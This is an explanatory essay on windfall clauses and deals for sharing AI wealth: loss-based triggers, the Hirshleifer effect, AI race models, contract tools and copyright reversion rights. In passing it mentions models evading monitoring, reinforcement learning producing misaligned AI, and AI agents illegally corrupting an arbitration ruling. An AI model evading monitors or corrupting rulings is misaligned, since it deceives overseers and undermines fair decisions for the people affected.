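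In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. He pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by getting rewards for good results. According to a Chinese report on his reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

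| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

If a company had promised to pay when one of its models reached the perplexity of GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 would have set off the payment but the more capable o3 would not have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's published figures. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, he found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He credited nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training, so a payment tied to perplexity could have missed most of it.

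A perplexity trigger might miss less progress in future, since OpenAI's pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.3. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that the capability scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose at the same perplexity about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall. The plausible range was 35% to 75%. He was not sure the result would hold for the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap pushed those companies to look for other ways to improve. If it does hold, a company could stay just short of the trigger for years while its AI kept improving at roughly half the usual speed.

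According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse although the model is no weaker. This would cost the company almost nothing. Accountants and auditors have had a long time to learn how profits are hidden, but nobody has comparable experience with perplexity.

Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their numbers. Mowshowitz noted that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another divides it into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.25. Both have a total loss of 250, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks 25% worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this. Finding a text to test the models on is harder. If the text is public, a company can train its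 model on it. If it is OpenAI's private code, outsiders can't check the result, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage.

The third objection is that a payment due when a model reaches a certain pretraining loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, because it would in practice tax better pretraining. Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining alone would have this effect, and he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A trigger based on profit or market value gives a company no reason to prefer one training method over another.

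Kaplan proposed tracking three other measures alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A broader set of measures would be harder to game. But two of the four could indicate that a payment is due while the other two don't, so the parties would need either a formula for combining them or a judge.

The threshold would also be hard to set. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Anyone drafting a payment clause would have to predict both that and how much money each ability would bring in.

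### When each trigger would take effect

A company usually gains capability first, then market value, then profit. It may have a very powerful model for months before investors learn about it, and its shares may then rise years before it earns the profits investors hoped for.

An early trigger is more likely to be wrong, because some impressive discoveries never make much money. Demanding cash from a company on the day its AI passes a test would be harsh. The company could instead issue shares to the public on that day, and if the discovery proved worthless, the shares wouldn't rise because of it.

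A missed trigger matters less for payments than for limits on development. If a company meets a payment trigger in 2030 and auditors only discover it in 2033, the company can still pay what it owed, with interest. A dangerous model that exceeds a safety limit may do harm before anyone notices. A late but reliable measure such as profit is therefore more acceptable for sharing money than for safety. But late detection may not recover the money if the company has grown powerful enough by 2033 to refuse to pay.

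## Why agreement is easier before anyone knows who will win

A company may have good reason to promise to share its wealth before it knows whether it will win. Most people and governments dislike large risks to their wealth. While several parties are racing for the same fortune, none of them knows who will get it, so each should prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble between everything and almost nothing. Once the race is over, the winner no longer has that risk to insure against, and if it has grown powerful enough to refuse a payment, it has little reason to promise one.

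If both sides dislike risk and either might lose, a deal can make both better off. This is separate from the argument about price. An early promise costs a company little only because the public can expect to receive little from it, so the company saves money at the public's expense.

### How news can prevent insurance

In an example from Forethought, one of two people will get 100 and the other 25, with an even chance of either outcome. Each values an amount at its square root, so an extra unit matters less to someone who already has many. The gamble's average value to each person is 7.5 (half of 10 plus half of 5), which is as good as a certain 56.25. If they agree beforehand to split the total equally, each is certain to get 62.5, so both gain even though the total is still 125.

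Now suppose that, before the two have signed, someone announces who will get the 100. The lucky one won't trade 100 for 62.5, so there is no deal. While either could still have been the lucky one, both would have been better off without the announcement.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer showed that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to reveal nothing until they had finished trading. This is a reason to sign an agreement before learning more, but not a reason to avoid learning more after signing.

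Hirshleifer's result is strongest when people can do nothing with the news except trade on it. If farmers learn early that the year will be dry, they can plant a different crop, and that benefit may outweigh the lost insurance. The working paper *The Two Faces of Information* describes a similar trade-off for people who have no insurance contracts. Public information helps them protect themselves but leaves them less able to share risks through the market. A warning that AI will soon replace translators is useful to a translator who can retrain, even if it comes too late for a deal with the company that built the AI.

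People who disagree about the odds may not want insurance. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners may still pay for the race together if each is sure of having the fastest horse. AI companies that are each sure of winning have a similar reason to race.

### The veil of ignorance

Philosophers have imagined a much deeper ignorance. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered people who choose the rules of a society without knowing which position they will hold in it. John Rawls developed a similar idea in 1971, which he called the veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people behind Rawls's veil know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own characteristics, their idea of a good life or the circumstances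 of their society.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about which rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would hold. Harsanyi thought they would weigh each position by its probability and pick the rules with the best expected outcome. Rawls thought they would pick the rules that make the worst position as good as possible.

Suppose one set of rules gives 9,000 units of wealth to the winner of a race and 1,000 to the loser. A second set gives them 2,500 each, because heavy sharing discourages so much work that half the wealth is never created. If people value wealth logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, an even chance of 9,000 or 1,000 is as good as a certain 3,000. People who reason as Harsanyi expected would therefore choose the first set of rules, while people who reason as Rawls expected would choose the second.

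Real negotiators have at best what Forethought calls a partial veil. The United States and China may not know which of them will pull ahead in AI, but each knows which country it is. They could agree on a division that is fair between them but leaves every other country with nothing. Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers would object, since any of them might turn out to live in one of those countries.

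### Two powers and 10,000 units

Forethought's main example is a race between the United States and China for a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one country to take control of nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so 10,000 units are worth 4, 100 units are worth 2, and 1 unit is worth 0.

At even odds, the race has an average value of 2 for each side, the same as receiving 100 units for certain. Each side would therefore accept any share above 100. Giving both sides that minimum leaves 9,800 units to divide, which Forethought uses as its measure of the gain from a deal. This gain is the amount the two sides together would give up to avoid the gamble, not new resources created by the deal.

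If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, its minimum is 10 to the power 4*p*, and the other side's is 10 to the power 4(1 − *p*).

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Other side's minimum | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader would accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. At 99%, a deal would still be possible, but the leader would insist on more than nine-tenths of everything.

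Both sides should expect the gain to shrink as news arrives, even though some news will make the race closer. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 70% or 90%. The gain is 8,409 today. It would rise to 9,353 at 70% and fall to 6,016 at 90%, for an average of 7,685. The average is lower than today's gain because a move toward certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal move toward even odds increases it. The two sides can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have changed their estimate.

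The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the gain evenly, a deal today gives the leader 5,789 units and the weaker side 4,211. A deal next year gives the leader either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values today at about 6,091. Waiting is worth only about 3,759 to the weaker side, so it can offer the leader 6,150 now and keep 3,850, which both prefer to waiting. Forethought relies on side payments like this to conclude that an early deal is always possible.

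### What the numbers depend on

There is a gain only if the powers dislike risk. A power that cared only about its average result would value even odds at about 5,000 units, the same as half of everything. In the square-root example, where the dislike of risk is milder, the gain at even odds is about 4,900, half of Forethought's figure. Companies may dislike risk less than governments do, because many of their shareholders can invest in several AI companies and then care less about which one wins.

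The two sides must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no split will satisfy both. People who have staked their careers on winning may well be this confident.

The winner also has to keep its word. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the essay, objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises. Forethought accepts that no higher authority can enforce a deal between great powers, though it hopes that AI could help them monitor each other and bind themselves. It adds that a deal can be worth making even if it might fail. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and there is an even chance that the winner will ignore an agreement to split everything equally. The agreement is then worth about 707 units to each side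 instead of 5,000, but that is still about seven times as much as no agreement. This calculation leaves out the danger that a side that trusts the deal may slow down and lose the race to a side that doesn't.

A company is easier to hold to its promise than a great power, at least while courts can still make it pay.

### Knowledge and danger in models of AI races

Several researchers have used game theory to study how knowledge affects a race to build AI. Their results describe how rational players would act under stated assumptions, not how real companies have behaved.

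*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

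With two teams and a maximum capability of 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is worse for each team to know only its own capability or for all capabilities to be public depends on the enmity between the teams. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can't raise its safety above 0.3 without tempting its rival to overtake, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. With the same enmity and a lead of 1, the leader can be completely safe.

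So learning how close the race is can do harm either way. Two teams that learn they are nearly level will cut corners on safety, although they still have strong reason to make a deal. If they learn that one is far ahead, the race becomes safer, but the leader loses interest in sharing.

The harm from public knowledge depends on assuming that the side with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. Public knowledge of capabilities was then safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead was nearly decisive. They mention that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

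Doubt about the technology itself can also make agreement easier. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states confident they can build superintelligence are more inclined to race, while moderate doubt widens the range of conditions under which both sides would rationally accept a pause.

Secrecy about current progress, by contrast, can make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can race or hold back while safety research advances at a steady speed. In their model, a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Rivals who want to keep an agreement therefore need to see what the others are doing, but regular reports on everyone's models would also show who was winning. Hirshleifer's point about timing suggests that the companies could sign before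 they know who will win and open their laboratories to inspection afterwards.

### Would companies join a windfall clause and stay in it?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack added a windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives a fixed share of its prize to good causes, but only if every company has signed. The companies don't regard this money as a total loss. Their "donation enmity" is 0 if donating the money is as good to them as keeping it, and 1 if donating it is as bad to them as a disaster.

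The clause makes winning less important, so companies take more care. The main example has two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the companies sign before they know anyone's capability, they gain even from a clause that gives away the whole prize, provided donation enmity is at most about 0.4. If they sign after learning everyone's capabilities, they can find a worthwhile clause at a donation enmity of 0.5 or higher, because they can choose one that is only as strong as it needs to be. With high enmity and many competitors, signing early is the option that works at higher levels of donation enmity.

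Suppose the companies have signed a clause giving away the whole prize, their donation enmity is 0.4, and one company then learns that it leads by 0.25. Without the clause, its safety would be 0.5 and its expected payoff 0.5. With the clause, it is completely safe and gets 0.6. It would like to renegotiate and give away only 62.5% of the prize, which would keep it completely safe and raise its payoff to 0.75. But it prefers the original clause to none. The simple argument that companies should agree before they know who will win therefore goes too far if it implies that a known leader has no reason to share, because a leader with a rival close behind may give up part of the prize to make the race safer. *The IAEA Solution* describes another such bargain, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

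Bova and colleagues' own equations cast doubt on their conclusion that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they knew their positions. A company that leads by 0.5 or more would be completely safe anyway, so the clause only costs it money. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 differ by at least 0.5 about 56% of the time. So in their main example, the eventual winner would prefer no clause more often than not, and whether it paid would depend on enforcement.

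In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Their 338 participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied.

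The researchers had expected participants' attitudes to risk, which they measured separately, to predict unsafe choices, but those attitudes did not. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned these last comparisons, and the experiment gave participants no way to share the prize. Still, the results are a reason for caution about models in which a dislike of risk explains everything, and they suggest signing an agreement before anyone has fallen behind.

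### Which agreements keep the gain

Not knowing who will win is a reason to bind the parties early, but it doesn't mean they must settle every term then. In Forethought's example, two powers with even odds of winning could sign a fixed even split, name a judge now to divide the resources later, or wait and bargain.

The table shows what each arrangement is worth to each side today, in units received for certain. Each side has an even chance of either result, and the sides split any gain from bargaining equally.

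| Arrangement | What one side may get | Worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, signed now | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Judge named now, who later gives one side 60% | 6,000 or 4,000 | 4,899 |
| Bargaining once the odds are 90 to 10 | 6,989 or 3,011 | 4,587 |
| Bargaining once the odds are 99 to 1 | 9,560 or 440 | 2,052 |
| No deal, or bargaining after someone has won | 10,000 or 1 | 100 |

Each side loses only about 100 units if the judge is unpredictable, so an open re-trigger agreed in advance can keep nearly all the gain, as long as the winner obeys the ruling. The parties also lose little by renegotiating if they do it while the race is still fairly close. But an agreement to renegotiate after a major discovery schedules the bargaining for the worst moment, because the discovery may itself move the odds from even to 99 to 1.

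Cash paid at signing also does little to share the risk. In Forethought's example, each power starts with only 10 units, so nothing they exchange at that point could protect the loser when the winner takes 10,000. The payment has to grow with the winnings, as it does with shares, a standing formula or an open re-trigger.

### Deciding too early

The main objection to early deals is that people may sign away things whose value they don't yet understand. Someone who can't imagine a use for great wealth might sell a claim to it cheaply and later think of many uses. Forethought distinguishes this seller from someone who regrets buying insurance they never needed, because the seller reasoned badly from the start. If AI has taken over most paid work, the seller may also have no way to earn the money back.

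Forethought's example is Russia's vouchers of the 1990s, which most people sold cheaply during hyperinflation, when they had no experience of shares. Forethought replies that society could require people to show they understand a deal before signing it, and add safeguards such as caps on what they may give away and terms for cancelling bad deals. It concedes that none of these is foolproof and that strict rules would also block some good deals.

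The Russian case is a weaker objection to a windfall clause than to deals in which citizens trade away their future wealth. People who receive money under a windfall clause give up nothing, unless their government promises in return not to tax or regulate the company.

Russia's experience shows how important it is that both sides be equally ignorant. The insiders who bought the vouchers knew much better than the sellers what they were worth. An AI company may have a similar advantage while its newest models are still private. If it knows that a breakthrough is close, it can propose terms that share little of the profits from it. The public would be safer if the company had to disclose, before signing, what its unreleased models can do. Both sides would then know more, which would reduce the gain from insurance, but the company could no longer exploit the public's ignorance.

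### How much is still unknown in late 2026

Nobody yet knows which of the leading AI companies will win. The high valuations of both OpenAI and Anthropic would make little sense if investors were sure that one would take everything. If three companies had equal chances in Forethought's example, the race would be worth only about 22 units to each, and a deal would leave about 9,935 units to divide. On these numbers, the leading companies still have a strong reason to insure one another.

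Such a deal might also slow the companies down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies that gain from arriving first but share the risk of a catastrophe. They get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months under a common rule on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the commercial prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. That figure is lower when the risk at full speed is lower, and it depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes of racing. The inputs are illustrative, but the results suggest that pooling part of the prize could make a large difference. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets up safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed,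 and in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

Almost everyone else already knows they won't own the winning company. In Forethought's example, a party with no chance of winning gets 1 unit whatever happens. It would accept almost any offer, but it can't insure the others against losing. Not knowing who will win therefore gives AI companies a reason to share with each other, but very little reason to share with the public. To share with the public, they need other motives, such as goodwill or fear of heavier taxes.

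Neither the public nor the companies know yet how much wealth AI will create or how many jobs it will destroy. Forethought gives an example in which Annie and Bob will own equal shares of an unknown total, either 100 units each or 10 each. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't, so both would rather have a deal than none if Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is large and she promises him 8 if it is small.

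A windfall clause does the opposite, because it pays the public when AI profits are large. If large profits come with plenty of well-paid work, a cautious public should, like Bob, give up some of the windfall in return for a guaranteed payment if AI disappoints. But if large profits come from replacing workers, the public will need the money most when the companies are richest, so a windfall clause is the right kind of insurance.

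## How an agreement can cover discoveries nobody could describe

Parties can reach an agreement more easily when they don't know who will win, but not knowing what the winner will discover makes the terms harder to write. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe distinguishes three kinds of ignorance that complicate drafting an agreement before advanced AI. "Uncertainty" means knowing the possible outcomes but not which one will happen, as with a coin toss. "Indeterminacy" means not knowing what the possible outcomes are. Someone about to roll a die from an opaque bag, without knowing how many sides it has, can't say whether a seven is possible. "Unfamiliarity" means not understanding an outcome even when it is certain. O'Keefe's example is a person who knows they are going to Uzbekistan but has never been there.

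A list of triggers deals only with uncertainty about which of the listed discoveries will happen. Suppose an agreement names ten possible discoveries and sets a payment for each. Nobody knows which of the ten will happen, but the agreement sets the payment for every combination. It sets no payment if the company makes an eleventh discovery, because the drafters didn't know that one was possible.

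Even a complete list of future discoveries can set the wrong terms, because its drafters don't know what life with those discoveries will be like. They might name a drug that stops ageing and give the public 20% of the profits from it. If the drug arrives as expected, everyone will agree that the payment is due. But the drafters were guessing when they chose 20%, because they had never lived in a society where hardly anyone dies of old age. People may need the drug itself more than the money. A standing formula such as the windfall function has the same weakness, because people chose its rates for a world they knew.

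### Five legal tools

O'Keefe describes five tools that lawyers already use when they can't foresee everything. They come mostly from ordinary business, and he accepts that their users were seldom thinking of changes as large as advanced AI.

The simplest way is an option, a promise to keep an offer open. A landowner might offer to sell a plot for $5,000 within 30 days and accept $100 for promising not to withdraw the offer. The buyer then has a month to find out whether the land is worth the price. A windfall clause could let the distributor buy 20% of the company's shares at the price at signing, at any time in the next 20 years. For the invented company, worth 100 at signing, the distributor would pay 20 for shares worth 2,000 after the surprise discovery. If the company failed, the distributor would not buy.

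An option postpones only the decision whether to buy. The parties fix the price, the number of shares and the deadline at signing, so a distributor with a 20-year option gets nothing if the company's value first rises in year 21. O'Keefe suggests combining options with other tools, for example giving one side an option to reopen talks.

Impossibility doctrines let courts release people from a contract when an event destroys one of its basic assumptions. If a fire burns down the grain elevator that a contractor is repairing, the contractor doesn't have to finish the repairs. Courts are much less willing to release someone when the deal has only become less favorable. In a standard example, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat price, and then fighting closes the Suez Canal and lengthens the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000. The shipowner must still deliver at the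 agreed price. Treaty law has a similar doctrine, but O'Keefe quotes a legal scholar who wrote that nobody had ever used it successfully in court.

A windfall clause could spell out its own version: "The company's duty to pay ends if a government takes over the company or money ceases to have value." But these doctrines can only cancel duties. If a court released the company because its discovery was so unexpected, the public would get nothing, and it can't use the same doctrine to claim a larger share. The company would probably struggle to win such a case, though, because it is hard to argue that enormous profits contradict the basic assumptions of a windfall clause.

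Contractual standards are deliberately imprecise terms, such as "best efforts", that someone applies to the facts later. A windfall clause might require the company to "pay a fair share of the profits from any discovery that this agreement does not describe". This would cover discoveries nobody foresaw, but a court might refuse to enforce it. In 1981 an American court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a new contract, because the court had nothing to measure their efforts against. In 1989 another court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the court could look at how other publishers sold books. No industry has a customary share of an AI windfall, so the drafters would have to specify how to measure a fair one.

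The choice of law also affects how well a standard works. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the duty of good faith in American contracts to block some of the ways a signatory could evade its obligations. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause, warns that English courts rarely read such a duty into a contract and often interpret it narrowly even when the parties include it. It recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the top and adding specific bans on foreseeable tricks, such as selling the AI in secret. These bans help, but they are another list, and the company's lawyers will look for what it omits.

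A renegotiation clause obliges the parties to talk again after certain events. A 1994 model contract for exploration and production in Qatar required both sides to negotiate in good faith if a new law hurt the contractor's finances, and to look for a solution that kept the deal's economic balance. A windfall clause could say, "If a discovery raises the company's value tenfold within two years, the parties shall negotiate a new share that keeps the balance of this agreement." But the talks may fail. O'Keefe cites an arbitration between Kuwait and an oil company in which the tribunal held that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree".

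His remedy is to decide at signing what happens if later talks fail, for instance by making the stronger side pay heavily. Suppose the invented company must pay 2,500 if talks after the surprise discovery fail. The public's negotiators would have no reason to accept less, and the company would have little reason to offer more. The clause would work much like a standing formula, except that the two sides could still agree on something they both preferred, such as free use of the technology instead of some of the cash.

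O'Keefe covers three kinds of third-party resolution, in which an outsider makes the decision. An expert can settle a technical question, such as what a laboratory is worth, quickly and with little chance of appeal. A dispute board, usually three neutral experts, follows a project from the start and rules on disputes as they arise. Arbitrators work more like a private court. The winner can enforce their award directly, while a decision by an expert or a board usually needs a further ruling first.

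Under a windfall clause, an expert might calculate how much value a discovery added, while arbitrators decide whether it was new and what share the public should get. The parties shouldn't name the expert at signing, because by the time of the discovery that person may have died, retired or taken a job with the company. They can name a body to choose the expert, but that body must still exist when it is needed. Experts and arbitrators also make mistakes, and an expert's decision is quick because it can't be appealed, which makes a bad one hard to correct. The essay *Law-Following AI 3* also warns that a party's AI agents might illegally corrupt the ruling.

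### Agreeing in advance to a later decision

O'Keefe thinks parties may need to agree at signing to be bound by some decisions made later, because an agreement could do harm if people apply it literally to a situation nobody considered. Those later decisions need limits, partly because a court won't enforce a contract if it can't tell what the parties owe.

Drafters can combine several of the tools to set those limits. An agreement could say, "If a discovery that this agreement does not describe adds more than 1,000 to the company's value, three arbitrators shall award the public between 10% and 30% of the added value, depending on how much paid work the discovery displaces." The surprise discovery in the invented example adds 9,000. Before signing, the company can work out that a discovery of that size would cost it between 900 and 2,700, without anyone having to describe the discovery.

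The drafters also have to choose the limits without knowing what the future will look like. A range of 10% to 30% may look generous at signing but turn out far too low if hardly anyone has a job. A wider range allows for more extreme changes, but it leaves the company less sure of what it is promising and gives a powerful party more room to abuse the terms. No wording avoids this trade-off. O'Keefe did not study how agreements fared in earlier upheavals, so his report shows that the tools exist but not that they would survive a change this large.

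### New uses and surprise bestsellers

Copyright law offers the closest working precedent. Authors often sell rights to a publisher or producer before anyone knows whether the work will succeed or which technologies will distribute it. Several countries let authors seek more payment later, under rules with different triggers.

| Rule | What sets it off | Who may use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
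| Germany's ban of 1965, replaced in 2008 | A type of use unknown at signing | Nobody needed to act | The author kept the right |
| Germany, section 31a | A grant that covers unknown types of use | The author, until three months after notice of the new use | The author can take the right back |
| Germany, section 32c | The start of a use unknown at signing | The author | Separate fair payment |
| Germany, section 32a | Pay that proves disproportionately low | The author | A further share of the proceeds |
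| EU directive of 2019, Article 20 | Pay that turns out disproportionately low | Authors, performers or their representatives | Additional pay |
| United States, 17 USC 203 | In most cases, 35 years since the grant or publication | The author or the author's heirs | The rights return |

Rudolph, in *Die unbekannten Nutzungsarten im Wandel der Zeit*, traces the German ban to a 1927 decision. Germany's highest court held that a contract for "all future rights" did not include film rights, because film adaptation was unknown when the parties signed. Two years later the court added that the fee in another contract bore no relation to such a broad transfer. The 1965 Copyright Act turned this approach into a general rule by voiding any grant of rights for unknown types of use.

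The ban protected authors completely, but publishers who wanted to use old works in new ways had to find every author and obtain consent. This kept works off the market, and Germany's 2008 reform aimed mainly to bring them to the public. Authors can now grant, in writing, the rights to uses that are still unknown. According to the English translation of the act from Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice, they can take those rights back until three months after the publisher sends notice that a new use is about to begin. If they don't, the publisher owes them separate, fair pay for the new use.

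Section 32a depends on how successful a work is, not on whether its use is new. Suppose a publisher pays an author a flat €10,000. If the publisher starts a previously unknown use that earns €5,000, section 32c entitles the author to some of it. If the ordinary printed book earns €5 million, section 32c gives the author nothing, but section 32a may entitle the author to more money, whether or not anyone foresaw the success.

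Success is probably the better trigger for reopening the terms on AI wealth, because it is easier to show that the public's share is tiny compared with the company's gains than to show that a discovery is really new. Someone still has to decide what counts as disproportionate, and the person claiming more has to find out how much was earned. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a claim by the screenwriter of *Keinohrhasen* (2007) and *Zweiohrküken* (2009), two hit German comedies. She had granted the rights for a flat rate and first had to learn whether the films had earned enough to entitle her to more.

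Two features of the German rules would be hard to copy in a private contract. First, if the publisher has sold its rights, the company that earns the unexpected profits can owe the author money directly, even if it never dealt with the author. A law on AI wealth could similarly reach the buyer of a small laboratory that later made a great discovery, whereas a windfall clause binds only its signatory. Second, authors can't waive their right to a share of unexpected profits in advance. The parties to a windfall clause can always agree to weaken it, and O'Keefe notes that the law usually won't let them give up that freedom.

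Copyright also differs because the author owns the work and therefore benefits when a contract fails to cover a new use. An AI company owns its discoveries, so the company benefits when a windfall clause fails to cover one, and the public needs broader wording than an author does.

A German decision of 1933 points to a simpler solution, which is to give the recipient a share of revenue. The court reasoned that this protects an author from giving away a work without benefiting from its later use. As with company shares or a standing formula, the recipient gains from an unknown use without having to prove that it was unknown.

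### How often people use these rights

The German rules served as models for Article 20, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright case law of the German Bundesgerichtshof 2015–2019* (2021). Article 20 applies where no collective agreement offers a comparable way to adjust pay. It lets performers ask for more pay, but few have received it. In the survey of 2,382 actors in 11 EU countries behind AEPO-ARTIS's *Acting Fairly?* (2026), 6% of those with contracts that provided continuing payments had asked for more under Article 20, as had 8% of those who had received a lump sum. Of the actors who asked, 37% got an extra payment, or about 3% of actors at most, and all of them were in Germany, Slovenia or Slovakia.

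Of the actors, 81% said that their lump sums were unfair, so satisfaction with their pay doesn't explain the low numbers. The most common complaint in their comments was blacklisting. A Dutch actor wrote that anyone who acts on these rights becomes "a difficult actor who will no longer be hired". Most actors also lacked the information they needed. Producers must report at least once a year on what a work has earned, but only 12% of actors with continuing payments had received the full information.

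The actors who answered may have been unusually unhappy, and AEPO-ARTIS has an interest in the result because it represents the societies that collect performers' royalties. It wants those societies to collect a streaming payment that actors can't sign away and don't have to request. Still, its evidence supports the proposal. A right that depends on a weak party confronting a strong one will often go unused. A large fund that distributes AI wealth doesn't have to fear losing work as an actor does, but a poor country that relies on a company's AI might hesitate to demand more money from that company. Payments should be due automatically, and the company should have to report its discoveries and earnings.

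The number of formal claims may understate the effect of such rights. *Rights reversion and contract adjustment* (2023), a study for the British government, found little data on how often creators use them. Experts told the researchers that creators tend to use them to prompt a renegotiation, and such deals are private. The study concluded that older versions had little effect, partly because they covered only gross disparities. The German and Dutch rules have more effect now that lawmakers have made claims easier.

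The American rule avoids arguments about novelty and fairness because it depends on a date. An author can end a grant made since 1978 once 35 years have passed. If the grant covers publication, *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Under 17 U.S.C. §203* gives the date as 35 years after publication or 40 years after the grant, whichever comes first. The author or the author's heirs must send the holder a signed notice and record a copy with the government, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Notices of Termination*. The rule doesn't apply to "works made for hire", according to legislative notes published by CounselStack. These are mostly works that employees create as part of their jobs.

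*U.S. Copyright Termination Notices 1977–2020* (Yuvaraj, Giblin and colleagues, 2022) compiles data on these notices. According to the British study, claims covered only 1.6% of registered works, partly because the procedure is complicated. This is less discouraging than it looks, because most works earn very little after 35 years and their authors have no reason to claim them. Creators of the most successful works are the most likely to claim, so a small share of works may account for a large share of the money.

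Once the rights return, the author can sell them again, to the same company or to a rival. This gives the author a strong fallback in renegotiation, because a company that refuses to pay more loses the work. A government could give the public a similar fallback by promising a signatory lower taxes in return for its windfall clause and having that promise expire on a fixed date. But 35 years would be much too long for AI, and a fixed date can fall long before or after the discovery that matters.

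### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to share wealth that did not yet exist. It declares the Moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its parties promised to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of those resources when it "is about to become feasible". The regime was meant to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries and for countries that had helped explore the Moon.

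This trigger covers any method of mining, including methods nobody had imagined in 1979. But the treaty doesn't specify who decides whether mining is about to become feasible, what share anyone will receive, or what happens if the talks fail. In O'Keefe's terms, it combines a renegotiation clause with a loose standard.

The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984, and after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024 it had only 17 parties, compared with more than 110 for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group that wanted people to settle in space, campaigned against it. Opponents feared that "common heritage" would mean an international authority with power over private mining, like the one governments were then negotiating for the deep seabed. The space powers also had little to gain, because the 1967 treaty already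 let them explore the Moon and joining the new one would have meant agreeing to share future profits with countries that could not get there.

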